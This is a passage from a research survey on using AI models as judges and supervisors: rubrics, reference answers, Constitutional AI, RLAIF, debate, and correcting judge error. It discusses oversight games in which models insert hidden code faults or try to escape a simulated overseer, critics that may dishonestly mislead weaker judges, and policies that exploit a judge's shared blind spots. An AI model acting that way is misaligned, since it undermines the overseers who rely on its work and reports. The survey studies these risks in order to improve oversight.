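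The judges mostly lacked the correct answer, not the ability to compare a response with it. A reference answer raised every judge's agreement with the markers to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the questions that judge had got wrong. It would have helped little if the main problem were that hard questions produce responses that are hard for anyone to grade. Even the small Qwen judge agreed with the markers more with a human-written reference than GPT-4o did without one.

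A judge can't fill this gap by writing its own reference. On the paired task, GPT-4o's agreement with the markers on questions it couldn't answer fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 with its own. The reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with the markers was 0.46 without a reference, 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, and 0.69 with a human-written one.

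Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people need only verify a model's answers instead of writing their own. This would save experts time, but the comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer. When no available model finds the right answer, an expert still has to write the reference.

The researchers also tested reward models, which scored each response without a reference. Some did no better than simply counting the words a response shared with the human-written answer. QwenRM had a similar weakness when choosing among answers to mathematics and coding questions.

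The judges in this study are also out of date, and current models could answer many of these finance questions. But developers train stronger policies on harder prompts, so a better judge may still be unable to answer many of them.

### An exam in Polish law

Legal questions add another difficulty because the right answer depends on the country. For example, the same answer about an appeal deadline could be correct in Germany but wrong in Poland. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that general-purpose models often miss differences between jurisdictions unless they receive detailed context.

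*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B, a Polish model, scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the exam answers, its grades differed substantially from the human assessments.

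This is one specialised exam, and the grades could differ because of strictness as well as missing knowledge. Given the low knowledge scores, though, missing knowledge is probably part of the explanation. If so, giving the judge the relevant statutes might help in the same way as a reference answer.

### Smaller checks for the judge

Experts can also write criteria for an AI judge to apply. For the migraine question, a doctor could write "warns against triptans". The judge then only has to find the warning in the response, which takes careful reading but no knowledge of heart disease. This is the best argument for AI judges in expert fields, because an expert can supply the judgment once and a model can apply it to thousands of responses.

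HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. It has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion. To validate this grader, the developers collected physicians' yes-or-no verdicts on criteria shared by many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 34 criteria.

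HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1, used as a grader, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Both rates ranged from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1's macro F1 score, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, but a grader that always chose "met" would score only about 0.44. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

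A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another is performing well, but its mistakes may still do more harm than theirs. Suppose each physician departs from the profession's consensus on a random 15% of cases. Two physicians will then agree about 75% of the time. A grader that is always wrong on the same 15% of cases, such as those involving drug interactions, will also agree with each physician about 75% of the time. The physicians' mistakes would mostly cancel out in a large training set, while the grader's would teach the policy to ignore drug interactions. A perfect grader would agree with each physician 85% of the time, so 75% isn't the highest agreement a grader can reach.

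On MedHELM, another set of medical tests, a panel of language models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 compared with 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this to the panel's greater consistency rather than to better medical judgment.

The validation also can't show whether a rubric omits something important, such as the warning about triptans.

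### Training a policy on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a policy on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, not experts, wrote the rubrics, using a reference answer as a substitute for expert guidance. They wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, a small model, GPT-4o mini, judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

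The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

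A weighted sum can favour a dangerous answer even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the migraine rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall, "does not recommend a triptan", with a total weight of 5.6. Answer B meets everything except the pitfall and scores 4.7/5.6, or 0.84. Answer A avoids the pitfall but misses one important and one optional criterion, and scores 4.6/5.6, or 0.82. A developer could prevent this by giving zero to any response that fails a safety criterion. The implicit version lets the judge treat the triptan recommendation as decisive, but that again depends on the judge's medical judgement.

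The implicit version did better overall. Compared with a policy trained on the judge's direct ratings without a rubric, it achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well because it missed what each prompt required.

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which already had human-written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric-trained policies in this table used the implicit version.

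| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Response only | 23.9% |
| Response and reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric made from a reference raised it by 12, so the two kinds of help overlap. The result for reference answers also fits *No Free Labels*, where the judge also became more useful when it didn't have to work out the answer itself.

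The researchers' weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference answer by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test prompts, though they call the improvement significant. Model-written rubrics beat human-written ones by 1.1 points, which is also a small gap, and the researchers treat the two as comparable.

### Who confirmed the medical gains

GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards during training and also graded the finished policies on HealthBench. Physicians had written the test's criteria, so the standard was partly independent of the model, but no physician rated the policies' answers for the main results. The policies may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini marks as meeting a criterion but a doctor wouldn't.

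The policy trained on direct ratings had the same judge, so it could also have learned the judge's weaknesses. But it never trained on rubrics, and HealthBench grading is closer to the rubric-trained policies' training, which could exaggerate their lead. The earlier validation doesn't settle this, because it tested GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o mini and used responses from models that hadn't trained against the grader.

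The GPQA result is better evidence because each question has a known answer, so the score hardly depends on the judge. It confirms that training on science rubrics made the policy better at choosing correct answers, but it can't show whether a medical explanation contains the necessary warnings.

Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics helped judges of every size choose a practitioner-approved answer over a deliberately altered version, and helped small judges most. This supports the case for smaller checks, but the test measured accuracy on fixed responses, which has been an unreliable guide to how well a judge trains a policy.

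A stronger test would have physicians compare answers from the rubric-trained and direct-rating policies without knowing which policy wrote each one. A few hundred comparisons would detect a large improvement, and the physicians could also look for dangerous advice that the rubrics missed.

### Getting more from a few experts

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment firm Vanguard trained a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the user's meaning and the important names and dates.

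Before any training, their method requires developers to compare the AI judge's rubric scores with a set-aside group of expert labels and see whether the judge ranks good rewrites above poor ones. This can catch a faulty rubric before the policy learns from it. It is much cheaper than having experts rate every response, but a rubric that works on 100 ordinary rewrites could still fail on the unusual ones a policy produces later.

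The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found documents containing the answer. The trained model did up to 6% better at finding such a document in the top three results than models trained on a simple hit-or-miss reward. An AI judge didn't produce that figure, so the model can't have raised it by learning what the judge favors. However, the reward included a graded version of the same search measure, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts' criteria added. The experiments also used general-knowledge questions, not the financial documents that motivated the method.

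Combining rubrics with automatic checks makes sense when only part of a task has a checkable answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes one study in which training on a mixture of the two worked better than either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. For a finance answer, a program could check the total while a judge checks whether the explanation follows the accounting rules.

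### When the experts disagree

Expert verdicts are an imperfect standard. In *No Free Labels*, all three markers gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of responses, even though the questions were supposed to have unambiguous answers and the markers had a written solution. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses with no clear consensus, so their figures measure the judges' performance on the less disputed cases.

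Doctors also disagree about ordinary clinical work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% for a borderline condition called atypia. In a related study, pathologists who saw the same atypia case twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in the HealthBench data. Nearly all of those cases had only two graders, so there was usually no majority verdict to use as a training label. Differences between individual physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between the criteria they were applying accounted for 15.8%. The rest came from the particular case or from physicians' inconsistency, which can't be separated because no physician graded the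 same case twice.

Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation was vague or left out relevant facts (28.0% of cases) than when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%). The rate for medical uncertainty was almost the same as for cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

A developer could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts to training prompts or by dropping vague prompts, but real patients often leave out important facts. If the man with migraines hadn't mentioned his heart attack, the best response might have been to ask about his heart before suggesting a drug. A policy trained only on complete prompts would have little chance to learn to ask such questions.

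## AI feedback as a way to supervise systems that people cannot check

A doctor can check an answer about migraines in a minute or two. It is much harder to check a program with more code than a team could read, or a proof that only a few mathematicians could follow. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people can't check unaided, or can't check in sufficient volume. AI feedback is one of the main candidate methods.

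That definition covers two claims that need different evidence. One is that AI feedback saves human labour by judging responses that people could have judged themselves. Researchers can test this by training one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, then asking people which policy's responses they prefer. The other is that AI feedback can supervise work that people can't judge. People can't provide reference judgments for such work, so researchers use stand-ins, such as a weak model judging a stronger one, or people answering questions outside their own field.

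The case for supervision beyond human ability depends on four premises:

- Judging work is easier than producing it, so a supervisor can be less capable than the system it supervises.
- People can state the principles that matter, and a model can apply them.
- Weak supervisors judge better with an AI system's help.
- The supervisor's mistakes differ from those of the system it supervises.

### Judging and producing

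Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that language models were better at checking answers to programming problems and abstract logic puzzles than at solving the problems themselves. The five models they tested on both tasks solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but correctly judged whether a proposed answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. If the proposed answers were correct about as often as the models' own solutions, approving every answer would have scored only 60% to 74%, so the models must have caught some of the errors.

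Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite research in which language models often couldn't show that a subtly incorrect program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one. The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a finished grid, but someone who doesn't already know that a drug is dangerous won't find out by rereading a medical answer.

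### Constitutional AI, step by step

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, is the best-known attempt to have a model apply written principles. The goal was to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. The researchers wrote 16 short principles and had language models apply them in two stages.

The first stage starts with a model that developers have trained on human feedback to be helpful but not harmless.

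1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. An instruction based on one of the principles asks the model to criticise its answer. It writes that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
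4. The model repeats the critique and revision, with a randomly chosen principle each time, until it has written four revisions.
5. The researchers train a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage follows the usual RLHF recipe, but a model replaces the people who would judge harmlessness.

1. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt.
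2. A feedback model reads the conversation, both responses and one principle. One principle asks which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two options become the label, so a label can be 70–30 instead of a plain win.
3. The researchers train a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
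4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's scores.

Crowdworkers then compared models in open-ended conversations, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They judged the models from this second stage more harmless than models trained entirely on human feedback, and not much less helpful.

This comparison probably favours AI feedback. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier human data chose the more harmless response, which tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The test therefore penalised the human-feedback model for evasiveness that its training labels had encouraged. New human labels collected under the new instructions would have made the comparison fairer, but collecting them would have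 taken much more work than rewriting a few principles. In that respect, the experiment supports the claim that AI feedback saves labour.

### How much the principles contributed

The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. For the largest models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference. Using more principles didn't improve the revisions' harmlessness scores either, though Bai and colleagues thought it made the revisions more varied.

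These results suggest that the model had already learned a workable concept of harmfulness and needed only an instruction to use it. They are good evidence that a model can apply a broad, familiar principle, but they don't show that it would apply a precise or unfamiliar one as intended. For the condolence letter, "be kind" might work well, but "don't claim a closeness to the dead man that the writer didn't have" would require more judgment.

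When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it usually strongly favored one answer, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 points between the two scores, while a 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.41. Even with this limit, training for too long produced policies that were overly harsh or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts.

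A written constitution has an advantage over tens of thousands of separate labels because people can read it and argue about it. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc and say that a larger group should develop future ones. They also say that this kind of supervision depends on the supervisor keeping pace in ability with the system it supervises and remaining aligned with people's goals. Their experiment didn't test whether either condition would hold for systems more capable than people.

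### AI labels compared with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback, often called RLAIF, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used a large model, PaLM 2 L, to label pairs of responses, and started the policies from a much smaller one, PaLM 2 XS. They had the labelling model judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the effect of their order. They trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on human labels for the same datasets, then used each to train a policy.

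Human evaluators compared these policies with each other and with a baseline trained without reinforcement learning. For the third task, which tested harmlessness, they rated each response separately.

| Human evaluation | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-feedback policy preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% | – |
| Human-feedback policy preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% | – |
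| AI-feedback policy preferred to human-feedback policy | 50% | 52% | – |
| Harmless responses: baseline | – | – | 64% |
| Harmless responses: human feedback | – | – | 76% |
| Harmless responses: AI feedback | – | – | 88% |

AI and human feedback did about equally well on summaries and helpfulness, and AI feedback did better on harmlessness. Both policies wrote longer responses than the baseline, which may have influenced the evaluators, but both stayed ahead of it after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label didn't improve on human labels alone.

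This is strong evidence that AI feedback can save labour. It doesn't show that AI feedback can supervise work beyond human ability, because the evaluators could read a Reddit post and decide for themselves which summary was better.

The labelling model didn't have to be larger than the policy. When PaLM 2 XS supplied the labels for summaries, evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the larger model did. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same model as both judge and starting policy. The judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and they used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of training a reward model. For example, a 60% probability of 7 and a 40% probability of 8 give a score of 7.4. Fractional scores lead to fewer ties than whole numbers would. Evaluators preferred the trained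 policy to its starting version 66% of the time. The model could apparently recognise better responses than it usually wrote, which supports the idea that judging is easier than producing, at least for ordinary conversation.

### How developers use AI feedback now

AI feedback began as a replacement for human preference labels. Lambert writes that developers now also use it to evaluate finished models and to grade responses against rubrics. Elasky and colleagues cite the 2025 technical reports for two large models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, as examples of training that uses human experts' labels, language models' ratings or both in areas where answers are hard to verify. They add that attempts to make the ratings more reliable often rely on experts again to design rubrics and select data.

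These uses mostly save labour, since an expert who can write a rubric could usually have graded the responses too.

### People assisted by a mostly correct AI

A person who can't judge an answer alone might be able to do so with an AI system's help. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always correct. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

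| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, accepted every time | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% |
| People with no AI help (ten only) | 73% |

The research took hours of work and did no better than accepting every answer would have. The suggested questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

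More troublingly, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second group of recruits, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. A wrong legal argument may contain several true statements, and a reader who confirms them may then trust its conclusion too.

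The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. Some questions might lead anyone to the wrong answer, with or without an AI's suggestion. A larger group researching the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would help separate the two effects. Individual ability also varied widely. In the group of ten without AI help, two people scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

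In an earlier study by the same team, 192 people answered four questions each and could talk with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. This result is exploratory and needs repeating, but it gives some support to the idea that supervisors benefit from hearing the opposing case.

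These findings conflict with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

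That strategy can raise accuracy even if the person never evaluates an argument. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to one in five, including one in five of those the model gets wrong. The person corrects 5 of the model's 25 mistakes, which raises the score to 80. If a better model answers 95 correctly, the same person can correct only one mistake. The benefit comes from questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as models improve.

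### Debate as a source of rewards

Debate provides the opposing case more systematically. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, a strong model proposes an answer and a second copy of the model critiques it, either agreeing or disagreeing. A weaker model reads both sides and decides whether the answer is correct, and in principle a developer could use that verdict as a reward. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic.

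They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with known solutions. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro F1 score compared with consultancy. It also shows how often the judge had done some checking of its own when it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
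| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, though a simpler judging prompt reduced the gain for the largest Qwen models to 7.3 points. It helped mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong answers. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer reinforces it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

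Debate had no clear effect where the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairings, the judge also checked less itself once a critic had responded, and often just summarised the critic's response. With only five pairings, the researchers can't separate these two possible explanations from differences in general ability.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. A second consultant, who also argued without a critic, didn't provide the same benefit on the programming problems. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement from a single independent critique.

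The successful judges came within three points of the critics' accuracy. This suggests that debate let the weaker model use the stronger model's judgment but not improve on it. That is valuable if the critic is honest, and nothing in the experiment rewarded it for misleading the judge. But the critic was a copy of the system under supervision, so developers who can't trust that system can't assume its criticism is honest either.

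The results support a limited form of supervision by a weaker system, on problems that a program could also have checked. Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate the verdicts were and didn't train any policies on them. They hope debate will also help with research plans and long pieces of writing, where a critic might point out a hidden assumption or an inconsistency, but they haven't tested this.

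### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the supervised system is working against its supervisor. They had language models play four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. From the results, they gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

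1/(1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' responses. In the debate game, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges. In a game about hidden faults in code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger attackers were more likely to insert a fault that worked, not because they hid it better.

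A weak overseer can also supervise a strong system through a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The gap in ability is smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage. Direct supervision then succeeds 9% of the time. With two equal steps, the chance of success is 50% at each step and 25% overall. With four, it is 76% at each step and 33% overall, and adding more steps lowers the overall chance again.

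Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate in each game for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Chooses the correct side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identifies a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
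| Wargames | Prevents a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much more successful than the other games partly because a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other three. The estimates generally fall further as the supervised system becomes stronger, although for debate they can't fall much below 50%.

These results are discouraging, and they test supervision beyond the supervisor's own ability more directly than the human comparisons do. But they come from simplified games in which models were prompted to misbehave, and the chain calculations assume that the steps are independent. Recchia and colleagues also question the encouraging trend for judges in debate. The questions did not get harder as the judges got stronger, so a stronger judge may have known more of the answers rather than evaluated the arguments better.

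### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A student model doesn't have to copy all of its supervisor's mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. Researchers at OpenAI found that the larger model could become more accurate than the smaller one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion.

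| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The "weak" supervisor was smaller than the student but more accurate at the start, because the researchers had already trained it on correct answers for each task. The experiment therefore shows that a student can overtake its supervisor, which supports the case for supervision beyond the supervisor's ability. It doesn't show how to train a useful supervisor for a task where nobody has correct answers.

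Part of the gain came from knowledge that the student already had but didn't use well. The student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. Another part came from new knowledge. The student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong.

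If this exchange of knowledge matters, students should improve most under supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. Goel and colleagues found that they did, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a simple agreement rate exaggerates their similarity. Goel and colleagues therefore designed a measure called CAPA, which compares the observed agreement with the amount expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

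CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

For each multiple-choice question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is the chance that both choose the right answer plus the chance that both choose the same wrong one. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.65. Two models with this accuracy that agree 90% of the time have a CAPA of (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, whereas independent models have a CAPA of 0.

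The researchers then had nine judges mark answers from 39 models as correct or incorrect, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and may also resemble a capable judge more closely. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

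A judge model that would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading will mark that answer as correct, even if it doesn't recognise or favour related models. Choosing a judge from another developer avoids direct self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and models available by early 2025, so it doesn't show whether current models make the same mistakes when they judge stories or medical explanations. The studies of judging and training report correlations, and the researchers say that proving causation would require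 making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

If the trend continues, capable judges will provide less independent supervision than their accuracy suggests. Suppose a policy and a judge are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, the judge will approve a wrong answer on about 1% of questions. If the judge shares half of the policy's mistakes, that figure rises to at least 5%. Training can correct the mistakes that the judge catches, but it reinforces the mistakes that the judge and policy share.

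## Detecting and correcting errors in AI feedback

Running a judge again won't expose the mistakes it shares with the policy, so a developer needs another source of information. People are the most trusted source, but experts have little time. Most remedies in this section either get more use out of a small number of human judgments or try to work without them.

### Correcting an average with a human sample

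Suppose an AI judge has marked 50,000 of a policy's responses and passed 70% of them. The developer picks 200 at random for people to check. On that sample, the judge passes 72% and people pass 60%. The corrected pass rate is the judge's rate on all the responses plus the average difference between people and the judge on the sample:

70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) compares with its own. If the sample is random, the correction removes the judge's systematic error from the average, however large that error is. The error is measured against the judgments of the people who checked the sample.

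The judge's verdicts can also make the estimate more precise, but only if they usually match people's. Suppose that in 16% of the sample the judge passes a response that people fail, and in 4% it fails a response that people pass. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 7 points for the 200 human labels alone.

Another method uses the judge's error rates. In this sample, the judge passes 93.3% of the good responses and 40% of the bad ones. If those rates hold for all 50,000 responses, an overall pass rate of 70% implies that (70 − 40)/(93.3 − 40), or about 56%, are good. This differs from the earlier estimate, which assumes that the 12-point gap, rather than the error rates, is the same everywhere. If a judge passes good and bad responses at similar rates, the denominator is close to zero, and a small mistake in measuring either rate can cause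 a large error in the estimate.

Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This can introduce some bias if the true rates lie outside the range, but it makes the estimate more stable. In their tests, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and making a separate estimate for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

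Estimating a judge's error separately for different groups of prompts can also show where the judge is unreliable. A judge whose scores are 12 points too high on average might be 5 points too high on four-fifths of prompts and 40 points too high on the rest.

A corrected average is useful for choosing between judges or checking whether a policy has really improved, but none of these methods corrects the labels used to train the policy. In the example, the developer learns that about 20% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. Subtracting the same 12 points from every score wouldn't help, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores.

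### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. According to the summary in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, no correction method can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge will still need at least 500 with such a judge.

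An example shows why such a judge helps so little. Suppose a policy answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. Among 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. Even if it catches every wrong answer, it also rejects 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. In this case, the simple correction formula would save no human labels. Giving the judge's verdicts the smaller weight that makes the estimate most precise would save about 44% of them.

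The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. A judge can save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The result applies only to measuring a model's average performance, so it doesn't establish how many expert labels a developer needs to train a good policy.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

If a developer can tell which verdicts are likely to be wrong, people can judge those cases and leave the rest to the model. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) does this for preference pairs. As Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar describe the method in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the judge compares two responses several times, each time from the perspective of a different simulated annotator, and the agreement among the verdicts serves as its confidence. A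 set of human labels determines how confident the judge must be for its verdict to count. Less certain pairs go to a stronger model or remain undecided, and people can then label the undecided ones.

The method guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people on the verdicts it accepts. If the minimum is 90% and the method accepts the judge's verdicts on 700 of 1,000 pairs, about 70 of those verdicts may still be wrong. The guarantee covers only the average, so all 70 errors could be about dangerous drug interactions.

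This system doesn't catch errors that the judge makes with high confidence. If the model hasn't learned that triptans are dangerous after a heart attack, its simulated doctor, pharmacist and patient will all miss the danger. All three may then prefer the answer that recommends sumatriptan, in which case the pair will never be sent to a real doctor.

The developer can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts. If 5% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. But it will probably miss mistakes confined to a rare kind of prompt, so the developer needs to sample high-risk topics separately.

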